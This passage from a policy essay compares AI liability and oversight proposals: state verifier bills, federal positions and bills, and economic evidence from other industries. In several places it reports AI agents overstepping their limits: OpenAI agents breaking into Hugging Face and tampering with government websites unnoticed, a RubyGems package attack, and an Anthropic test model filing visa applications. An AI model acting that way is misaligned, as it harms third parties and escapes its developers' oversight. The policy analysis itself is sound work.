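Connecticut will test the idea on a small scale. Its Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). Each applicant must define an acceptable level of risk and propose ways to measure whether AI models meet it. Fathom describes the benefit to verified companies as "evidentiary support in private civil litigation", which is far weaker than Ohio's presumption.

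A research institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. The pilot must end by 31 March 2031, after at most three and a half years. The evaluators could learn whether developers volunteer and whether IVOs find problems, but they are unlikely to learn whether verification prevents catastrophes, since none may occur in that time. The department must run the pilot "within available appropriations", so it may face the shortage of money that Ball predicted for government oversight.

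### Illinois's shield without a verifier

Illinois considered removing liability for catastrophes without requiring any outside check. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, and OpenAI supported it. Press accounts of the bill differ, so its exact conditions matter. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, as the bill is formally called, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if:

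- it "did not intentionally or recklessly cause the critical harms";
- it "published a safety and security protocol on its website" and "adhered to that safety and security protocol prior to the release" of the model; and
- it "published a transparency report on its website" when it released the model.

The protocol would summarize how the developer tests for dangers, secures its models and responds to problems. The transparency report would summarize the test results and what the developer did about them. Developers could redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets or proprietary information.

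A critical harm means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, gives these thresholds but omits that the harm must also come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. So if a hacker directed a model through each step of an attack on a power grid, the developer would not be protected, however large the damage.

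Other parts of the bill are looser than the press accounts suggest. The developer has to follow its protocol only until it releases the model. If it stopped monitoring users after that, it would keep its protection unless a court found it reckless. It also doesn't have to publish either document for a new model if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference from a model it has already evaluated in a similar way. A developer that wrongly but reasonably expected a new model to be no more dangerous than the last would therefore be protected without publishing anything about it.

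A developer with a suitable protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The federal option would involve real outside scrutiny, and the agency could publish information about models already on the market. But the developer could publish its own documents instead.

The thresholds would also create an odd incentive. If an AI agent acted alone and did $900 million of criminal damage without killing or injuring many people, its developer might owe the full amount, but at $1.1 billion the developer would owe nothing. The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses almost the same thresholds to do the opposite, making developers strictly liable once the harm is large enough.

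#### OpenAI, Anthropic and the critics

According to Munis, an OpenAI spokesperson said SB 3444's approach reduced the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while letting people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI also hoped that state laws would shape a national framework. These reasons support publishing safety plans, but they do not explain why a developer should need protection from liability to publish one.

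Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its relations with state and local governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This overstates the protection, since developers would still be liable for reckless conduct and for harms outside the definition.

Anthropic supported SB 3261 instead. Munis reports that this bill would require developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection. It would also create a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. Developers would be liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The bill would therefore add to developers' liability, but for harm to children rather than for catastrophic losses.

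Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that SB 3444 set the bar very low. She expected intent to be very hard to prove in an AI case, and said that fault typically does not matter when a company does something highly dangerous. Her second point assumes that courts would treat frontier AI like blasting with dynamite, which Weil thinks they are unlikely to do without a new law. Even under ordinary negligence, a developer that was careless but not reckless could owe damages, and SB 3444 would remove that liability. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible" because it gave near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement.

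Developers need the bill's protection less if victims would rarely win negligence cases anyway. This weakens one possible defense of the bill, that it would not take much from victims because negligence by a developer is already so hard to prove.

SB 3444 never got out of committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026. Illinois lawmakers instead passed SB 315, which will require third-party audits from 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

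### How much oversight the protection can buy

The earlier example of a $100 billion accident shows when this exchange would make people safer. Suppose the law made developers strictly liable but released verified developers from all liability for such an accident. Suppose also that the verifier required $100 million of precautions, which would cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%.

| | Developer with $10 billion | Developer that can pay in full |
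|---|---|---|
| Spending on care without the exchange | $0 | $300 million |
| Expected harm without the exchange | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Part of that harm left with victims | $900 million | $0 |
| Expected harm after verification, all left with victims | $500 million | $500 million |

The exchange works well with the first developer. Victims give up $100 million of expected compensation, but expected harm falls by $500 million. The exchange works badly with the second developer, which already had good reason to be careful. That developer cuts its spending on care to the verifier's standard, so expected harm more than doubles and victims lose all their compensation.

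If a stricter verifier required $300 million of precautions, the richer developer would join and stay as safe as before. The $10 billion developer would refuse, because it would be spending $300 million to avoid an expected payment of $100 million. A developer with little to lose in court will not pay much for protection from lawsuits, so a voluntary scheme has the least influence over the developers that liability deters least.

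Developers may have other reasons to join. Ball expects large corporate customers to value certification, perhaps so much that it matters more to developers than the threat of a fine. If he is right, lawmakers could get developers to accept the same checks while offering them less protection from liability. California's law will test this to some extent, since it offers developers little besides certification.

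The bills also differ in how much outside checking they would lead to. SB 3444 would have removed nearly all liability for the worst disasters without requiring anyone outside the developer to examine a model. Ohio's bill would also limit liability a great deal, but an IVO would have to keep monitoring the models it verified and withdraw verification from a developer that refused to cooperate or fix problems. California offers developers almost no protection from liability and may get few audits in return. Connecticut's exchange is also modest, and its pilot limits how many verifiers can take part.

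Ramakrishnan fears that liability alone will discourage developers from looking for dangers. Ohio's bill has an advantage here because a developer would keep its protection if it found a danger, reported it to the IVO and fixed it, but could lose that protection if it hid the danger. But the duty to report covers only risks that someone has identified, so a developer that avoided looking could still benefit unless the IVO made it carry out the tests.

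### The dispute over paid verifiers

Because developers would choose and usually pay their verifiers, the verifiers might compete by being lenient. Weil raised this objection in his July 2026 article, comparing AI verifiers to credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage bonds paid the agencies that rated them. An agency that gave a low rating risked losing the bank's next bond to a competitor, and many top-rated bonds later lost most of their value. A developer could put similar pressure on a verifier, especially if only a handful of frontier developers were buying its services.

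Ball's main safeguard is the commission's power to revoke a verifier's license, which would end the liability protection of every developer that verifier had certified. If a lenient verifier certified both OpenAI and Google, and a poorly checked Google model caused a disaster, OpenAI could lose its protection too. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a verifier known to be lax.

This safeguard depends on developers knowing how strictly a verifier treats their competitors, although much of the verifier's work would be confidential. It also depends on the government being willing to revoke a verifier's license. If one verifier certified four of the five largest developers, revoking its license would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission might look for a reason to avoid doing so. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and expects the commission to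 reserve it for serious misconduct.

Ohio's rule is stricter on paper, because the attorney general would have to revoke an IVO's license if a model it had verified caused a material harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent, even if the IVO had done its job properly. The attorney general could first give the IVO a chance to correct the problem if the public interest required it. But revoking the license wouldn't help the people already harmed, because the developer's protection depends on whether an IVO had verified the model when the injury happened. An IVO could also loosen its tests as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would then have six months to reject the change.

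Conflict-of-interest rules could reduce the pressure on verifiers. California lets an IVO accept payment at reasonable market rates from a company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and the IVO must remain free from the company's control. Ohio's attorney general would have to write conflict-of-interest rules covering IVOs' funding and the composition of their boards. Ball suggests making verifiers' staff sell their shares in AI developers, keeping people with recent industry experience off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with such experience.

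These rules deal with bribery and divided loyalties better than with competition for customers. Under California's rule, an IVO would be paid even if it failed a developer, but the developer could hire a more lenient IVO the following year. Neither California's law nor Ohio's bill has the government assign verifiers to developers. Doing so would remove much of the pressure to be lenient, but it would also remove the competition, which Ball wants because he expects it to keep compliance costs down and encourage better inspection methods.

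IVOs would also have less to lose from a mistake than the insurers Weil prefers. An IVO that wrongly approved a model might lose its license and future fees, but under Ohio's bill a mistake alone would not make it liable for damages. Suppose an IVO with $20 million of annual revenue approved a model that caused a $100 billion disaster. It would lose only $200 million of revenue, even if it would otherwise have stayed in business for another ten years. Lawmakers could require IVOs to put up money that they would forfeit after a serious failure, but no IVO could put up enough to cover a catastrophe.

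## Relying on the courts alone, or on regulators alone

Caps, industry pools, government fees and licensed verifiers would need new laws. Senior officials in the Trump administration argue that existing law already makes AI developers pay for the harm they cause, and that this is enough to keep them careful. Others want direct safety rules because no payment can undo mass deaths.

### The Trump administration's case for existing law

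Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the administration's position in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Bessent told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI companies "liable for what they build and generate". According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, he urged Congress to refuse the liability exemption he said the companies wanted. The Blaze's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026) reports that he later told CNBC "it is humans who are responsible, not the AI".

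Bessent was only partly right about what the companies wanted. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so competitors could discuss safety and coordinate a slowdown. That exemption would not have stopped victims from suing Anthropic. But OpenAI had supported Illinois's SB 3444, which would have removed most liability for the worst disasters.

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told both companies that they could slow down if they wanted to, but should not ask for regulation in return. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he warned that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. He argued that customers also punish companies for unpredictable models, and he opposed any approval process that would replace product liability.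 But he would accept narrow transparency and audit standards if the auditors were truly independent, according to 凤凰网's account of a Bloomberg interview, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026).

President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). Eastland adds that Trump wanted the Justice Department to intervene if models got out of hand. But Attorney General Todd Blanche said he would not do "regulation by prosecution" and would act only against clear violations of the law. Townhall's *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* (2026) also quotes him saying that the country did not need new AI laws for now. If the law on rogue agents is unclear, this policy leaves oversight of developers mostly to private lawsuits and the states.

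On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) links the statement to incidents that Anthropic had just reported. One of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the force called reporting an obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

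The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to coordinate civil and criminal cases involving AI. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will focus on misuse by foreign states, criminal groups and companies that break the law. It will also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation".

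The administration has not applied its liability policy consistently. In March 2026, the White House proposed a national framework under which states should not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. Because American product liability is mostly state law, a developer whose model helped a criminal shut down a port might face none of the exposure that Sacks described if Congress adopted that recommendation. In November, Treasury nominee Rebekah Jurata declined to tell senators who should be responsible if a rogue agent made an unauthorized bank transfer, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

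### Does existing law cover rogue agents?

Existing law is most likely to hold a developer liable when its own test goes wrong. Legal experts quoted in The Indian Express's *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* say a developer could be liable if its agent hacked another company during testing, because there might be no careless customer to share the blame. The victim would have a stronger case if the developer had ignored warnings from its own employees.

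A case about something no model had done before would be harder to win. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers if they consider AI socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence, which depends partly on whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. Calo warns of possible "victims without perpetrators", but he still thinks negligence law can push developers toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

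Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, argues that a developer can be responsible for a known kind of failure even if it could not predict each output, which partly answers the problem of foresight. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* explains that he would trace responsibility through five sets of human choices: the system's objective, its training, how a company deploys it, what users tell it to do, and how the company monitors it afterwards. Under this approach, a victim would have to show that OpenAI could have foreseen its agents escaping and attacking someone, but not that it could have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular. After the incidents of 2026, developers could hardly deny that risk. But the first AI catastrophe might be a new kind of failure, which developers could still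 call unforeseeable.

Responsibility is also unclear when several companies have modified an open-source model, or when a user deliberately tells an agent to break the law. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts at an October event in Congress discussed both problems and warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent acted unlawfully. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would address part of the intent problem in civil cases. Under the bill, courts would presume the AI had whatever mental state the claim required unless the defendant proved otherwise, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*.

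Courts have begun to receive test cases. In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a state court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group. The next day, a California nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under a state unfair competition law. The Florida case is unusual because the state wants the court to require outside oversight before a disaster, while most lawsuits seek money afterwards.

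Several bills in Congress would make lawsuits easier or broader:

- The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court. Stone (2026), in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, adds that it would also cover companies that misuse an AI system and harm someone.
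- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It could make both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them liable, in civil and criminal cases, when agents hack something, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).
- A House Democrat released a draft on 7 October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for "catastrophic" AI risks the same day.

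### Shavell's four factors

Shavell's 1984 paper *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* identifies four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better. Lawsuits tend to work better if companies know more about the risk than regulators do, and lawsuits often cost less to administer than rules. Rules work better if companies could not pay for the harm or would probably not be sued for it.

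#### Who knows more about the risk?

A developer that must pay for harm can use everything it knows to decide how careful to be. A regulator that knows less may impose the same rule on very different models. Suppose one model could cause a $100 billion accident and another only a $1 billion accident. With the same three options for care as in the earlier example, society would want $300 million of precautions for the first model and none for the second. A rule requiring $300 million for both would raise the second model's total cost, including expected harm, from $10 million to $302 million.

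Developers usually know more about their own models than officials do, which is a reason to favor lawsuits over regulation. But developers do not always know what their models are doing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without the company's knowledge, and only when it reviewed earlier hacks did it find that they had also meddled with government websites. Developers may also know less than the government about biological weapons or the defenses of a power grid. An inspector with access to both the developer's and the government's information could sometimes understand a risk better than either the developer or an ordinary regulator.

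#### Can the developer pay?

Developers' inability to pay for catastrophic losses favors using rules to prevent them. The developer with $10 billion of assets spends nothing on precautions when it faces only strict liability, but a regulator could bar it from releasing a model until it had spent $300 million on them. The rule would work even though the developer could not pay for a $100 billion accident.

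The largest developers can already pay substantial claims. CSIS reports that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds and was considering using investors' money for future settlements. But a $100 billion judgment would be more than 60 times as large as that settlement. Rules also depend on a penalty the developer cares about. Fines, like damages, are limited by what a developer can pay, so the power to stop a release or a training run matters more.

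#### Would anyone sue?

Companies take less care if they expect to escape some of the lawsuits they deserve. Suppose a developer could pay for a $100 billion accident but had only a 50% chance of being held liable. Its expected cost would be lowest, at $350 million, if it spent $100 million on care. If it were certain it would be held liable, it would spend $300 million on care.

The cumulative number of American lawsuits related to generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to figures cited by CSIS. But someone harmed by an AI agent may not know whom to sue, unlike an author whose book a company copied. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced the RubyGems registry to pause signups. Independent researchers later connected the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. It could be even harder to prove that a model's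 advice had helped someone start an epidemic.

Incident reporting makes lawsuits more likely because victims can learn from the reports who harmed them. The Super Intelligence Force's demand for immediate disclosure could therefore help the administration's own liability policy, if developers obey it. The demand is also a safety rule, so even the administration does not rely on the courts alone.

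#### What does each system cost?

Courts need to deal only with harm that has happened, whereas a regulator must inspect careful companies as well as careless ones. Lawsuits are therefore often the cheaper way to control common, minor failures, such as a chatbot promising a customer the wrong refund. A regulator could not afford to check every company that uses a chatbot.

There are far fewer frontier developers to inspect, and the possible losses are far larger. A regulator that cost $100 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced the annual chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. But its rules could cost much more than its budget by delaying useful models, so whether it was worth having would depend on how well it chose what to restrict.

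Together, the four factors favor lawsuits for ordinary AI harms and strongly favor rules where a catastrophe is possible. The main weakness of such rules is that regulators may not know which precautions work.

### Why lawsuits and rules can work better together

A modest rule can correct some of the worst failures of liability without making every developer take the same precautions. The table compares the effects on three developers. Two have models that could cause a $100 billion accident, but only one could pay for it. The third has the safer model from the earlier example and could pay in full. Each figure is the cost to society of precautions plus expected harm.

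| Policy | Dangerous model, can pay in full | Dangerous model, $10 billion of assets | Safer model, can pay in full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $500 million | $1 billion | $10 million | $1.51 billion |
| Rule requiring $100 million of care, no liability | $600 million | $600 million | $105 million | $1.305 billion |
| Rule requiring $300 million of care, no liability | $500 million | $500 million | $302 million | $1.302 billion |
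| Strict liability and a rule requiring $100 million of care | $500 million | $600 million | $105 million | $1.205 billion |

The combination has the lowest total cost. The rule makes the $10 billion developer take some precautions, and liability makes the richer developer do more than the rule requires. If the regulator could identify the safer model and exempt it, a rule requiring $300 million for the other two would lower the total cost further, to $1.01 billion. The case for a modest rule is therefore strongest when the regulator cannot tell dangerous models from safer ones.

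Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson found another reason to use both courts and regulators in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). Under a negligence rule, a company may not know how much care a court will expect. Suppose the developer that can pay in full is certain that a court would accept $300 million of precautions, but thinks there is a 70% chance that it would accept $100 million. Spending $100 million would cost the developer $250 million on average, including damages, so it would not spend the $300 million that would be best for society. In other cases, a company may spend too much because a little extra care would make it much less likely to lose in court.

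Safety rules can reduce these errors. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson show that a government that uses both liability and safety rules should require a lower level of safety than if it used rules alone. This result fits American AI law especially well if Calo is right that courts will apply negligence, because courts have not yet decided what reasonable care means for a frontier model.

For the same reason, a developer that follows the rules should usually remain liable. Otherwise the richer developer in the table would spend only $100 million on precautions. Ohio's bill could have this effect.

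### Bills that rely on oversight

Illinois's SB 315 requires third-party audits from 2028, while Ohio would keep verification voluntary and reward it with a presumption against liability.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress based on a policy framework it published in June 2026. The framework covers only companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department.

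Outside evaluators registered with the department would periodically examine developers and their models. Payment could not depend on the result, but developers could still pay the evaluators, who might compete for their business by being lenient. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

Only the Commerce Department could then act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The judge could halt it only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. None of the incidents that developers had disclosed by early November had caused harm on that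 scale, according to Baker Botts.

Imminent danger may be hard to prove in time to prevent an accident. If evaluators thought a model had a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion accident over the next year, the expected harm would be $1 billion, but a judge might not consider the danger imminent. The government would have more time to act if it could require repairs as soon as an evaluator found a serious weakness.

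The draft would also limit the government's power to make developers suspend their models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Under the draft, such an order would probably need a judge's approval. That could protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but it would slow the government's response to a real emergency.

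The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, possibly including Illinois's audit requirement. Those categories do not include ordinary lawsuits for damages, so victims could apparently still sue developers.

House members introduced a competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the summer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than that bill. Another bipartisan bill, introduced in July after the Hugging Face attack, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further by creating a Cabinet-level agency and banning superintelligence.

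Congress had not passed any of these proposals by late 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills. Democrats then won majorities in the November elections, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This may help the October proposals, but Trump could still veto them.

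### How each side answers the other

Supporters of lawsuits argue that companies often gain control of the agencies meant to regulate them. Hawley raised this objection at a Senate hearing in May 2023 and proposed letting anyone harmed by AI sue. Bessent warned in September 2026 that large AI companies could capture their regulators. Anthropic's draft gives critics some reason for concern, since a developer proposed the rules and they would let developers pay the evaluators. A developer would find it harder to capture every judge and jury that might hear a case against it.

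Lawsuits can also address dangers that regulators missed. An editorial reprinted as DT Next's *Product liability* notes that lawsuits forced the makers of cars, airplanes, tobacco and opioids to change how they did business. But tobacco and opioid companies faced their largest settlements only after their products had killed many people. Courts could learn from those cases because the harm continued for years, whereas a single AI catastrophe might do most of its damage before the first hearing.

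Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic, made a similar point to Hawley at the 2023 hearing, warning that litigation can take a decade or more. Marcus (2026) argues in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* that AI needs both lawsuits and regulation, as aviation does. He quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who notes that cars, planes, drugs and financial services all have government standards, outside checks and incident reporting as well as liability. Marcus says Hawley now also supports both lawsuits and regulation.

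The EU also uses both courts and regulators. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) compares Sacks's preference for product liability to the EU's strict liability rules for software. But the EU also imposes safety requirements on developers of general-purpose models, so it is not an example of relying on the courts alone.

Even Sacks would accept independent audits, so the disagreement narrows to whether officials should be able to stop a model before it causes harm. Sacks opposes an approval process, while supporters of direct rules think that waiting for a lawsuit could be fatal. Florida's case against OpenAI could show whether a court will intervene that early under existing law.

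## Whether liability makes companies more careful, judged from other industries

The examples so far have used hypothetical figures to show how liability might make a company more careful. Other industries provide better evidence, because a new law or court ruling has sometimes changed liability for one group of companies but not for a similar group. Several economists have used these natural experiments to compare how careful the two groups were afterwards.

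### Making Texas drillers prove they could pay

An oil well can pollute groundwater, and plugging it costs money once it stops earning any. Small drillers could once leave these costs to others by going bankrupt. In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring drillers to arrange private cover, such as a bond, for damage that their own assets could not pay for. Insurers charged each driller based on its safety record and ability to pay for environmental costs.

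*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compares small drillers with large ones using state administrative records. Large drillers already had enough assets to lose, so the law should have changed their behavior very little. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows violations of water protection rules in the two years before and after the law passed. As the judgment-proof model predicts, small drillers' violations fell noticeably, while large drillers' barely changed.

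Only part of the improvement came from drillers becoming more careful. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Some high-cost production, which may have cost society more than it was worth, stopped.

Small and large drillers differ in more than their assets. If something else had affected small drillers at the same time, such as stricter inspections, it could have produced a similar pattern.

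#### Bonds that are too small, and wells that change hands

The law did not end the problem of abandoned wells. According to Inside Climate News, Texas has more than 159,000 inactive wells and a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, which are unplugged wells whose operators have gone out of business. Bonds often cover a small fraction of the cost of plugging a well, so an operator can meet the requirement and still leave most of the bill to the state.

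Companies can also sell a well before they have to pay to plug it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American oil and gas wells change hands frequently. Wells that earn little are especially likely to be sold, and to go to companies with lower revenue. After a sale, a well produces about as much as similar wells, but the new owner is less likely to plug it.

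A company's weak finances can even weaken oversight of it. *Too Liable To Regulate*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a study of coal mines and onshore gas wells that found regulators reduce enforcement against operators that cannot afford their cleanup costs. Strict enforcement might push such a company into liquidation and leave the state with its abandoned mines and wells.

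### Charging gas stations according to risk

In 1988, federal rules began requiring gas stations and other owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. Owners needed at least $1 million of coverage for each leak, from either a private insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana soon set up funds, financed mainly through fuel taxes. Owners typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, whether it was new or badly corroded.

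The funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states over 14 years, using records on about 236,000 tanks.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Change, from unrounded rates |
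|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, which switched to private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | −3.95 |
| Illinois, which kept its fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | −2.42 |
| Indiana, which kept its fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | −1.77 |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules required better tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Over eight years, this meant about 3,200 fewer leaks, which saved around $400 million at an average cleanup cost of $125,000.

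Under both systems, owners in Michigan had to pay for cover against cleanup costs. The main difference was that private premiums depended on the tank. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year earlier, a saving that a flat fee didn't offer. Yin and colleagues estimate that bringing the expense forward by a year would cost the owner about $2,700, so early replacement paid for itself under private insurance.

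About half of Michigan's additional improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout the period, and the rest came from shutting its leakiest sites faster. The two states closed almost the same proportion of sites overall, so Michigan did not improve simply by losing more gas stations.

These results support Trout's argument that the government should charge AI developers according to risk. They do not show what would happen if the government removed liability, because owners in all three states had someone else to pay for their leaks.

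#### Was it the premiums?

Only one state switched, so something else that happened in Michigan could explain part of the difference. Michigan also started with older tanks and the highest leak rate, so it had more to gain from the December 1998 federal deadline for protecting old tanks against corrosion. The study's margins of error account for mistakes in the records but not for these differences between states.

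The switch may also have led to stricter enforcement of the technical standards, because private insurers had less reason than state funds to be lenient. A federal official told Yin and colleagues that state funds sometimes paid owners who had broken the standards, even though they could refuse, because withholding the money would have delayed the cleanup.

Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums low. Yin and colleagues consider this unlikely but cannot rule it out. Owners faced fines of $11,000 a day for failing to report a suspected leak, and anyone buying a site would normally test the soil. Nine other states have since closed their funds to new claims, and the researchers suggest repeating the study there.

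In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue that insurance can work where fines and safety mandates fail, partly because firms may ignore the mandates.

### Protecting parent companies from their subsidiaries' debts

The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up. Cleaning up the most dangerous sites costs an average of $43 million each, which can bankrupt the subsidiary that ran the site. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when the parent company had to pay. Some made it pay if it had controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to, while others did so only in narrow circumstances, such as fraud.

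In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent company could still be liable if it had run the polluting site itself, but ordinary supervision of a subsidiary was no longer enough. The ruling therefore gave parent companies new protection in regions that had used the broader tests and changed little elsewhere.

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to study industrial plants from 1994 to 2003. Their sample covers 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants in the affected regions with plants elsewhere that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, the affected plants released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. The increase was about 17% if the parent was publicly traded.

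The researchers found little change in production or employment, so the plants were not simply making more goods. The plants made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, such as modifying equipment, but did not cut back on cheaper measures such as better record keeping. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries with poor records of paying their bills, whose parent companies were most likely to have faced a claim before the ruling.

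The ruling gave no new protection to plants without a parent company, and their emissions did not change noticeably. If a local recession or a change in attitudes to pollution had caused the increase at the other plants, it would probably have affected these plants too.

The percentages are approximate. Plants report their own emissions, and nearly 85% of the entries for individual chemicals show no release into the ground. The study analyzes the logarithm of emissions after adding one pound to each figure, so its percentages only roughly indicate the additional pounds of waste. It also measures pollution rather than illness or cleanup costs, although it found a similar increase for chemicals known to harm people.

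For a parent company, the ruling worked much like a lower liability cap, because a cleanup could usually no longer cost the parent more than its subsidiary was worth. The results suggest that capping an AI developer's liability below what it could otherwise pay might also make it less careful. Even without a cap, a parent company could limit its liability in a similar way by putting a risky AI product in a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law also held the parent liable.

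### Treating patients who cannot sue

The US military health system provides a test of complete immunity from liability. During the period Frakes and Gruber studied, active-duty service members could not sue over negligent care at a military hospital. Their family members could sue over care at the same hospital, and both groups could sue over care at a civilian one. The NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) notes that researchers rarely get to compare similar patients who differ in whether they can sue.

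Active-duty patients may need different treatment from their families, so comparing the two groups directly could be misleading. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which changed where patients went for care. Service members who moved to a civilian hospital gained the right to sue, which their families already had. If, for example, spending rose by 3% for families and 8% for service members after a closure, the extra five percentage points could reflect the new threat of lawsuits.

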